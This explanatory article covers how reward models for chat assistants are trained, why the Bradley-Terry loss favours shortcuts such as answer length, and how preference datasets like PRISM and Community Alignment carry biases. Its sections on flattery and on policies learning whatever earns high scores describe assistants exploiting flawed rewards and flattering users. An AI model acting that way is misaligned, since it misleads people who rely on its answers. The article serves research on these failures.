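# Shortcut learning and dataset bias in reward models, and whether such models can make chat assistants safe and fair

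## How reward models are trained and used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. The score stands in for human judgement. Developers of chat assistants ask people to compare answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

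A reward model can predict people's choices for the wrong reasons. Suppose people mostly chose the longer of two answers because it tended to include a warning they needed. A model that gives every long answer a high score will then predict most of their choices correctly. Length is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but is not what makes an answer better. Dataset-level bias is a related problem. It is a pattern that comes from how researchers built a dataset (which models wrote the answers, whom they recruited as raters) and has little to do with what people value. The question is whether an assistant trained on scores with these faults can be safe and fair.

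### From text predictor to chat assistant

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents. It becomes good at continuing documents and picks up whatever biases they contain. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the result as a document generator. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the version of post-training that later work followed. They used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of assistants. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), still treats the same four-step sequence as the standard framework.

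**Supervised fine-tuning.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful text. The contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. This method requires someone to write a good answer for each prompt, which is slow and sometimes beyond the writer's ability. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that people can often tell which of two answers is safer or more helpful even when they can't write the ideal one.

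**Collecting preference pairs.** So the team next had contractors rank between four and nine of its own models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label that records which one a person preferred. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) explains that many later projects skip the ranking and show raters just two answers, sometimes with a scale for marking how much better the winner is.

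The labels depend on who does the rating and what instructions they are given. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When helpfulness conflicted with safety, as when a user asked for something potentially harmful, the team prioritized helpfulness during training but told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

To build the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned language model of 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer (the part that produces the next word) and had the network output one number instead. It then trained this network to score the preferred answer of each pair above the rejected one. At first, the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. Many of those pairs shared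 answers, so the team fixed the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. In a separate check, reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of raters outside the groups with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all the raters in this check came from the same screened workforce.

Developers then use the reward model to train the assistant, which is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step, without human labels. The reward model replaces human raters here, and it scores even kinds of answer that no rater compared. Developers can then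 collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process.

Most model providers still rely heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, though they disclose little about how they do it. One major provider uses Constitutional AI, in which an AI system replaces some of the human raters. Published research therefore describes the open versions of these methods much better than it describes how any particular commercial assistant was trained.

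### The Bradley-Terry loss

"Score the preferred answer above the rejected one" has to become a quantity that a computer can reduce. The usual choice comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two strengths. For a reward model, the probability that the label is right becomes

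p = sigmoid(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), a curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives one half. The loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, −ln p, and training adjusts the network to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) applies this same loss, four years after InstructGPT, to pairs about helpfulness and pairs about harmlessness.

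If the preferred answer in a pair scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference, or score margin, is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the scores are 5 and 1, the margin is 4, the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

| Score of preferred answer | Score of rejected answer | Score margin | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
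| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 102 | 101 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

In the last row, the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round, and the loss is about four times that of the first row. In the third row, adding 100 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, because the formula uses only the margin between them. Zhao concludes that a raw score is not an absolute grade. If both answers in a pair are dangerous and a rater picks the milder one, training pushes its score above the other's, and the label doesn't record that neither was acceptable.

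The formula also has no term for the reason behind a choice. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question. The rater prefers the cautious one, which admits uncertainty, to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label records only that the cautious answer won, not how much the rater valued caution, how much they would normally value brevity, or how they would choose between two longer answers. A reward model that scores caution highly gets this pair right, but so does one that scores length highly. Distinguishing the two models requires pairs in which the more cautious answer is not the longer one.

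### Discriminative, implicit and generative reward models

The InstructGPT pipeline uses a discriminative reward model, a separate network trained only to score the preferred answer in a pair higher than the rejected one. Two other designs are also widely used.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does away with the separate network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the assistant itself can serve as its own reward model. Its implicit score for an answer is

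β × ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

where β is a fixed positive number. An answer scores well if training has made it more likely than it was at the start. Rafailov and colleagues reached this expression by taking the optimisation step of RLHF and solving it for the reward. The solution contains an awkward extra term that depends on the prompt alone, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, and β is 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, and the probability that the label is right comes to 0.53.

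DPO thus removes the need for a separate reward model and a reinforcement-learning loop, but it learns from the same labels through the same loss. It may also rely more on surface features. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models, the kind DPO trains, with separate scorers. They trained both on the same public preference data, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the researchers reworded or translated the test answers, the implicit models ranked them less accurately than the separate scorers did. On maths and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit models did as well or better.

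Razin and colleagues think implicit models fall behind separate scorers because an implicit score depends more directly on the particular words in an answer. They also tested whether the cause could be that implicit models have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check, which is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the separate scorer, even though it could not produce a single correct route. This suggests that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them.

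A generative judge is a language model that writes its assessment as text. In the set-up that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the judge receives instructions, the user's prompt and two answers. It writes an explanation and ends with a verdict, A or B. The score is the log probability the model assigns to the verdict letter.

Training a judge to write reasons for its verdicts may not make up for a loss that ignores reasons, because developers usually reward the judge only for reaching the right verdict. With two possible verdicts, a judge can be right by luck or for weak reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge called both factually correct and chose the better-structured one. The human reviewer had chosen the same answer because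 the other contained historical errors. Wang and colleagues estimate that 20–30% of correct verdicts come with flawed critiques. Their figures for single models include 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a small open judge. They had a language model compare each critique with a human-written one, so a sound reason could count as a flaw if the human hadn't mentioned it. They checked this comparison method on only 49 examples.

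Researchers classify reward models in different ways. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) treats discriminative, generative and implicit rewards as three separate categories. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classifies implicit models as discriminative, since both produce only a number. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, count DPO as non-discriminative. The narrow sense of "reward model", a separate scorer that developers train on pairs, is the one that matters for the argument against these models.

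### The argument in six premises

The case against discriminative reward models as a foundation for chat assistants runs as follows.

1. The usual training loss rewards any feature that separates preferred from rejected answers, whatever people's reasons for preferring them.
2. Preference datasets are full of features that separate the two without making an answer better.
3. Reward models learn these shortcuts, and memorise the exceptions, the pairs in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer.
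4. Ordinary tests miss this, because the shortcuts that work in the training data tend to work in the test data as well.
5. Safe and fair judgement depends on those exceptions, such as the request that an assistant should refuse although compliance usually wins.
6. Optimisation passes the faults on to the assistant, because the policy learns whatever earns a high score.

Therefore, discriminative reward models are not a reliable basis for consistently safe and fair assistants.

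This chain of premises is a reconstruction, prompted by a July 2026 study by Verhoeven and colleagues. They report findings about what reward models memorise and caution that such models cannot yet judge answers where the right judgement depends on context. They trained no chat assistant, describe their results as associations, not causes, and call for research into the role of the Bradley-Terry loss. Premises 1 and 6 therefore need evidence from elsewhere. Premise 5 rests partly on a view of what safety and fairness require, which no measurement of a reward model can settle.

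The InstructGPT results give some reason to doubt the conclusion. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter assistant to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. The assistants made up information 21% of the time on tasks where they should have used only the supplied material, against 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no significant improvement on two standard tests of social bias. RLHF clearly improved average behaviour on several measures of safety. But the argument is about consistency, and average behaviour can improve while a reward model still misjudges the uncommon cases in premise 5.

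The conclusion is also limited to explicit reward models trained on human labels. DPO uses the same loss and data, so premises 1 and 2 apply to it too. But Verhoeven and colleagues leave for later work whether implicit reward models memorise the same things, and what effect replacing human labels with AI feedback would have.

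## Why the training loss favours shortcuts

The first premise is that the usual training loss rewards any feature that separates preferred from rejected answers. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for people's reasons, but that alone doesn't explain why a reward model would come to rely on the wrong feature when the training data also contain a right one. Research on ordinary classifiers offers an explanation. It applies to reward models because training one is, as Zhao puts it, logistic regression on differences between scores. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, uses cross-entropy loss, which is also the most common loss for training classifiers.

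### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures with the same layout easily, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. It had learned to tell stars from moons by their position. People would have used shape, but position worked just as well on the training pictures.

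Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply the idea to reward models. They divide the features of an answer into those that reflect what people want and spurious ones, such as length or an agreeable tone. A reward model has learned a shortcut if it ranks pairs of answers well when the spurious features accompany the preferred answers, but much worse when they don't.

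Geirhos and colleagues separate shortcuts from other features by how far beyond the training data each one still works. The table below applies their scheme to answers and adds a row for features that make an answer slightly better.

| Feature | Example | Predicts training labels | Predicts labels in new pairs from the same source | Predicts labels in pairs from elsewhere | Makes an answer better |
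|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | An even number of words | No | No | No | No |
| Overfitting feature | An odd phrase from one preferred answer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shortcut | Length, where longer answers usually won | Yes | Yes | Unreliably | No |
| Minor cause of quality | Tidy spelling | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly |
| Main cause of quality | Accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

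Testing on new pairs from the same source exposes overfitting but not a shortcut. Giving too much weight to a minor cause of quality is a third problem. For example, a reward model should give tidy spelling some weight, and is wrong only if it gives it too much.

### One hundred preference pairs

A small example shows how training can favour a shortcut over a more reliable feature. Suppose that in each of 100 preference pairs, the preferred answer is better by 0.05 on a faint quality feature, such as accuracy that only a careful reader would notice. In 90 of the pairs, the preferred answer is also longer by 1, and in the other 10 it is shorter by 1. Quality therefore predicts every label, while length predicts 90% of them.

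A linear reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Its score margins are

ordinary pair: 0.05 × quality weight + length weight

exception: 0.05 × quality weight − length weight

Training starts with both weights at zero, so every margin is zero and the model gives every label a probability of 0.5. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, then changes each weight in proportion to the feature difference times the prediction error, averaged over all pairs. The prediction error is 1 minus the label's probability, so it starts at 0.5 for every pair. For quality, the average is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. For length, the 10 exceptions cancel 10 of the 90 ordinary pairs, so the average is 0.5 × (90 − 10)/100 = 0.4. The first step therefore moves the length weight 16 times as far as the quality weight, although quality is the more reliable feature.

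*When Distance Distracts* (2025) derives a similar product for neural reward models. The strength of an update depends on the prediction error and on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. If the network represents a correct answer and a wrong one similarly, the pair produces only a weak update, even when the model ranks the two badly.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the labels) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In the 100 pairs, quality is more predictive and length is more available. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on artificial data in which the core feature predicted 90% of labels and a second feature predicted 85%. When they made the second feature easier to extract by amplifying it 64-fold, the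 networks relied on it more than the best possible predictor would.

With only these two features, though, the linear model learns to rank the exceptions correctly too, after about 4,000 steps at a step size of 1. The length weight passes 2 within about 20 steps but later settles near 1.1. The quality weight grows without limit because quality helps with every pair, so length matters less and less.

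This process ends at the maximum-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. Adding the two margin formulas cancels the length weight and shows that the quality weight must be at least 20. The solution is therefore a quality weight of 20 and a length weight of zero, so a model with only these two features ends up ignoring length.

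### Storing the exceptions

A real reward model has many more than two features. Almost every pair contains wording found in no other pair, and a large network can learn to respond to it. We can represent this by giving each pair its own memory feature, equal to 1 in that pair and 0 in all the others. The model now has 102 weights for 100 pairs.

Suppose the length weight has reached 2.2 and the other weights are still near zero. The model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 in ordinary pairs and 0.1 in exceptions, so the prediction error is 0.1 for an ordinary pair and 0.9 for an exception. Each exception's memory weight grows by 0.9/100 = 0.009 per step. The average error over all pairs is 0.18, so the quality weight also grows by 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009. But a unit of memory weight adds 1 to that exception's margin, while a unit of quality weight adds only 0.05. Memory therefore corrects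 the exception 20 times as fast as quality does, and as the errors shrink, the quality weight grows more slowly.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the same sequence in discriminative classifiers generally. A classifier first uses the shortcut to fit the majority of examples. The loss on those examples then flattens, which leaves little signal for learning the core features, and the classifier overfits the minority.

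The maximum-margin solution for the larger model follows from a short calculation. Write q for the quality weight, l for the length weight, a for the memory weight of each ordinary pair and e for that of each exception. Giving every pair a margin of exactly 1 requires

0.05q + l + a = 1

0.05q − l + e = 1

The total to minimise is q² + l² + 90a² + 10e². Using the two conditions to replace a and e, and setting the derivatives with respect to q and l to zero, gives

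q = 4.5a + 0.5e

l = 90a − 10e

These four equations have one solution, with q about 1.68, l about 0.73, a about 0.19 and e about 1.64. Allowing margins above 1 would not reduce the total, so this is also the maximum-margin solution. The table compares it with other ways of giving every pair a margin of 1.

| Features in use | Quality weight | Length weight | Memory weights | Sum of squared weights |
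|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 20 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Memory only | 0 | 0 | 1 each | 100 |
| Quality and memory | 4 | 0 | 0.8 each | 80 |
| Quality, length and memory | 1.68 | 0.73 | 0.19 (ordinary), 1.64 (exceptions) | 33.6 |

The model ranks all 100 training pairs correctly. But a new pair has no stored memory weight, so its margin depends only on quality and length. A new ordinary pair gets a margin of 0.084 + 0.726 = 0.81, while a new exception gets 0.084 − 0.726 = −0.64, which the model ranks incorrectly. If 90% of new pairs are ordinary, the model's accuracy is 90%, the same as always choosing the longer answer would achieve.

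Without memory features, the model can fit the exceptions only by using quality. If it has spare capacity, it can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions one by one. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, found this contrast in a classifier trained on artificial data. The shortcut matched the label in 90% of training examples and was easier to learn than the reliable feature. The classifier relied on the shortcut at first, but ended up using the reliable feature when the inputs contained nothing specific to each example. When the researchers added random features specific to each example, it memorised the minority of examples where the shortcut was wrong and failed on new examples of that kind. They also proved a version of this result for linear models.

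If the quality difference were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the same calculation would rank new exceptions correctly, but only by a small margin. Training on about 900 pairs in the same 90:10 mix would have the same effect, because each added exception needs its own memory weight while a single quality weight serves them all. More data can help, but Geirhos and colleagues caution that even very large real datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

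### The pull towards large margins

The calculation assumed that training moves toward the maximum-margin solution. Cross-entropy encourages this because it never quite reaches zero. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, larger margins still reduce the loss, so the weights keep growing. For linear models, mathematicians have proved that their proportions then approach those of the maximum-margin solution.

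Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that this tendency alone can produce shortcut learning, even when the shortcut adds no information about the training labels beyond what a stable feature provides. Many earlier explanations assumed that the shortcut helped to predict those labels. In the artificial data that Puli and colleagues used, one stable feature determined every label, a shortcut ten times as large matched the label 90% of the time, and another 298 features were random noise. The researchers trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

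The model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around one billionth. Its test accuracy stayed below 40%, even though using the stable feature would have given 100%. It scored about 90% on test examples where the shortcut pointed to the right label and about 30% on the rest. It had used the noise to memorise the training examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, as the model in the 100-pair example used its memory features.

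Puli and colleagues then proved that a maximum-margin model will depend more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut is large enough, and there are enough noise features for the number of exceptions. The model doesn't need more weights than examples. Their model had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, which was more than enough to memorise roughly 100 exceptions.

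Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found linear models relatively unbiased. The two results are compatible, because Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only the two features, so there was nothing else to memorise. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced a bias towards the more available feature, and deeper networks were more biased. Reward models are deep, nonlinear networks with plenty to memorise in their training data, so they could acquire shortcuts by either route, though neither study tested a reward model.

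Long training also doesn't match practice well. Puli and colleagues trained for up to 50,000 passes through the data, whereas OpenAI's first InstructGPT reward model overfitted after a single pass. But stopping early doesn't necessarily help, because after 20 steps on the 100 pairs, the model already depends almost entirely on length.

Shortcuts are also more useful in preference data than in Puli and colleagues' data, because no feature determines every human preference. Even InstructGPT's screened contractors often disagreed. When quality doesn't explain every label, length may improve predictions on the training data. If it does, even the best possible predictor of those labels would use it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts from this situation and treats surface features as genuine predictors of the preferred answer in the preference dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference.

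### What comparisons cannot settle

So far, we have assumed that we know which feature is quality. In practice, developers have no label for quality, only people's choices between answers, and many different reward functions can explain the same choices.

One source of this freedom is harmless for training. Since only the margin affects the loss, a reward model could add 50 to the score of every answer to a cooking question and subtract 50 from the score of every answer to a medical one without changing its loss. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model identify the true reward only up to a constant shift for each prompt. The shift doesn't change which assistant is optimal, because training compares possible answers to the same prompt.

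A more serious problem is that the training loss does not distinguish a cause from a correlate. Suppose the preferred answer were longer in all 100 pairs. A model that used only length, with a weight of 1, would give every pair a margin of 1. So would a model that used only quality, with a weight of 20. The two models would have the same loss, and adding a million more pairs of the same kind would not change that. They would rank answers differently only when the better answer was shorter.

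The 10 exceptions in the original data are evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, but they don't prove that quality is the cause. If the better answers also happened to sound slightly more confident in all 100 pairs, confidence would explain the labels equally well. To separate confidence from quality, researchers could rewrite answers so that only the tone changes and ask people to compare them again. Without such a test, researchers have to assume which patterns will hold elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues argue that preference data alone can't justify the assumptions needed to identify causes.

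Wang and colleagues describe how a Bradley-Terry model has to infer people's reasons for their preferences from statistical patterns in similar examples, and patterns across the whole dataset can bias it further. Zhao notes that the rejected answers may come from the same model as the preferred answers, an earlier version, human writers or a generator designed to produce bad answers, and that this choice determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. For example, if the rejected answers all came from a model that wrote briefly, the reward model could learn to tell the answers apart by length alone.

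### How far the premise holds

Shortcut learning also occurs outside reward models. Geirhos and colleagues collect cases from image recognition, language processing, hiring software and animal research, including one in which rats that seemed to distinguish colours were smelling the paint. Bayat and colleagues report that a standard classifier of hair colour in celebrity photographs reached 95.6% accuracy on average but 47.2% on the combination of hair colour and gender it classified worst. Puli and colleagues' theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and any other loss with an exponential tail, meaning one that shrinks exponentially as margins grow, so switching to another loss of this type would not remove the problem.

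This generality supports the premise, but it weakens any claim that reward models are uniquely flawed. A classifier with a shortcut can still be useful if new data resemble the training data. Whether a reward model can be equally useful depends on what happens when an assistant trains against its scores, the subject of the sixth premise. The theory also doesn't show how much the loss contributes to the faults of actual reward models, a question Verhoeven and colleagues leave open.

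Another objection is that length sometimes does make an answer better. A longer answer may include a warning that the reader needs, and a model that gave length no weight might then lose useful information. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true reward no longer depends on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. By that definition, length is spurious if a separate feature already records the warning, but it may count as relevant if none does. They acknowledge that length partly indicates quality. Hermann and colleagues treat reliance on a feature as a matter of degree, counting only the reliance beyond that of the best possible predictor. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. The loss rewards length wherever length predicts the labels, but whether the resulting weight is too large depends on the prompts and answers the model is used on.

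The most direct challenge comes from Puli and colleagues themselves, who designed losses to remove the pull towards large margins. Their margin-control losses fall until a margin reaches a set value, then rise, which pushes all margins towards that value. In the two-feature version of the 100 pairs, any positive weight on length gives ordinary pairs larger margins than exceptions, so the margins can be equal only if that weight is zero. Puli and colleagues proved a similar result for their artificial data when a linear model has fewer weights than examples.

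Equal margins no longer guarantee this when the model has spare capacity. The model with memory features gives all 100 pairs a margin of exactly 1 but still misranks new exceptions. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that many equal-margin solutions exist in such cases, and that training determines which one the model learns.

Even so, the losses helped in their experiments on large networks, which had more weights than examples. They tested four versions against standard training on three datasets and measured accuracy on the group where each model did worst. On the hair-colour task, that accuracy rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%, depending on the version. On a toxic-comment detection task, it rose from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. These are averages over only two training runs, and tuning the standard method's settings could also change its hair-colour result by more than 20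 points.

None of these experiments used preference pairs. People prefer some answers slightly and others strongly, so a loss that pushes every margin towards the same value could discard differences in preference strength that a reward model should learn.

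## How bias enters preference data and reward models

The second premise is that preference datasets are full of features that separate preferred from rejected answers without making an answer better. Bias in a reward model has four main sources, and only the first two listed here count as dataset-level bias of this kind. The models that write the answers may have stylistic tendencies that happen to correlate with being preferred. Researchers may recruit raters in a way that ties some preferences to one batch of people. Raters may reward something they wouldn't defend on reflection, such as flattery. Finally, a reward model starts out as a pretrained language model, which has biases from before it is trained on any comparisons.

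### What raters reward

Researchers used to study preference datasets by picking a few features in advance, such as length or politeness, and measuring whether people preferred responses that had them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to find the features automatically.

The researchers first use an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active units, reduces the difference to 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes how the two answers differ. Another model applies that description to 300 more pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the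 resulting labels don't correlate with its values. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of their results. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and HH-RLHF is a collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic.

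| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM dataset | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment dataset | Takes an optimistic view and leaves out criticism | +12 | 10% |
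| Community Alignment dataset | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

LMArena's voters penalize refusals, while HH-RLHF's raters penalize answers that comply with unethical requests. Developers often mix datasets like these, so a reward model may be trained on contradictory preferences about when to refuse.

The features capture much of what a reward model can learn from the labels. They predicted preferences with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices, and 60.4% of those explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random.

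These are still correlations, and Movva and colleagues note that a feature can influence a reward model without having caused anyone's choice. The individual descriptions may also be unreliable. When Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the method for their own study, they struggled to find the same features and got many near-identical descriptions.

### Why flattery is a different problem

The optimistic answer that leaves out criticism is the feature in the table closest to flattery. Someone who asks about a weak business plan may enjoy such an answer and lose money by relying on it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) warns that when people are short-sighted or lack information, their preferences can work against their own interests. For example, some people want chat models to seem human, despite evidence that this can do harm. In the PRISM data, phrases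 such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered an answer's rating.

Flattery can predict raters' labels without making an answer better, either because raters like flattery or because it accompanies something else they like. It is a shortcut only in the second case, and would stop working when the data change, whereas a real taste for flattery would keep predicting people's choices in new data. Researchers could test this by asking raters to compare an answer with a more flattering version of it, as they could for a confident tone. If the raters had no preference, a reward model that relied on flattery had learned a shortcut. If they chose the flattering version, the reward model had learned the labels correctly. The problem would then be using those labels to measure what is good for people, and more comparisons from the same raters would only reinforce that problem.

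Correcting a fault of this kind requires overruling the raters. Movva and colleagues did this with LMArena, where votes against refusals often favoured toxic content. They relabelled the harmful examples and report a 37% gain in safety on RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models, with no loss of overall performance. Few people would object to overruling a vote for toxic content, but overruling a preference for optimism is harder to justify, because some people may want encouragement even after thinking about it.

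There is little evidence about what raters would endorse on reflection. Kirk and colleagues surveyed people about how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity, and later asked them why they had chosen particular answers. The two sets of replies correlated only weakly. People may choose against their considered views, but Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation.

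### How the two datasets were built

The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both contain conversations in which the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answers. The table compares PRISM with the English-language part of Community Alignment that Verhoeven and colleagues studied.

| | PRISM dataset | Community Alignment dataset (English part) |
|---|---|---|
| People in conversations | About 1,400 | About 770 |
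| Source of the answers | 21 models in the first turn, then the model the person rated highest | One model throughout |
| Answers per turn | Up to four, then two | Four |
| What people record | A rating from 1 to 100 for each answer | Their favourite |
| Preference pairs | About 57,900 | About 137,000 |

For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. In late 2023, participants filled in a survey and then held up to six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something that mattered to the participant, and two about something that people around them disagreed on. Participants received no guidelines on what a good answer was. They rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the number it produced.

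Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, had found that different chat models give similar answers on social and cultural matters, so even a pool of 21 models offers less variety than its size suggests. They therefore prompted a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to write four answers that reflected different values. In about 2% of conversations, they also supplied the opening prompt, so that several people would judge answers to the same question.

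### Artefacts of who wrote the answers

Training on the PRISM dataset can teach a reward model to recognise which model wrote an answer. A first turn with four answers from different models yields six pairs, while a later turn yields only one. At most about 19,200 of the 57,900 pairs can come from later turns, so at least two-thirds compare answers by different models. Some models were also more popular than others. In Verhoeven and colleagues' analysis, models whose preferred answers received high ratings usually received high ratings for their rejected answers too, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A reward model can therefore predict many labels by recognising a popular model's style, without learning what people liked about its answers.

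That popularity depends on the setting. Kirk and colleagues found that zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial topics but not in those where participants could choose any topic, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. They also found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in the PRISM dataset than in LMArena's vote-based rankings, while zephyr-7b did significantly better. A reward model that had learned to favour zephyr-7b's style would predict labels well in the PRISM dataset but less well on LMArena, as we would expect of a shortcut.

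Kirk and colleagues instructed all 21 models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway the ratings. Longer answers still tended to get higher ratings. Numbered lists and closing questions also raised ratings, while refusals lowered them. Together, the features they tested explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. This is some evidence against the claim that preference data are "full of" superficial cues, although a handful of features can't capture everything that makes one model's style recognisable.

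Recognising which model wrote an answer does not help predict preferences in the Community Alignment dataset, because the same model wrote every answer. Movva and colleagues found that the answers differ mainly in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Answers in the PRISM dataset differ more in style, tone and whether the model refuses to answer.

Using one model limits what the dataset can measure, because raters can only show preferences about things that vary between the answers. If Llama always writes in the same tone, the ratings can't show whether raters would prefer another. The instruction to write varied answers could also skew the results. The 34-point penalty for emphasising sustainability may have arisen because raters disliked the subject, or because the instruction led Llama to raise it when nobody had asked.

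### Artefacts of who was recruited

Zhang and colleagues had trouble finding enough participants with less formal education, so they recruited a second wave to increase that group's share. In the English part of the dataset, this wave supplied 13% of participants, including about nine in ten of those with no more than secondary schooling. Education and recruitment wave therefore almost coincide. If the second wave differed in some other way, for instance in the instructions people received, that difference would look like an effect of education.

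A reward model isn't given the wave a participant belongs to, and a simple bonus for the second wave would add equally to both answers' scores and cancel out of the margin between them. The model could exploit the wave only by picking up clues to it in the prompt and scoring the answers differently as a result. If second-wave participants preferred shorter answers, for example, it could learn to reward brevity whenever a prompt resembled theirs. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models handled this group's pairs differently, but they found no difference in the group's English or choice of topics that would explain it.

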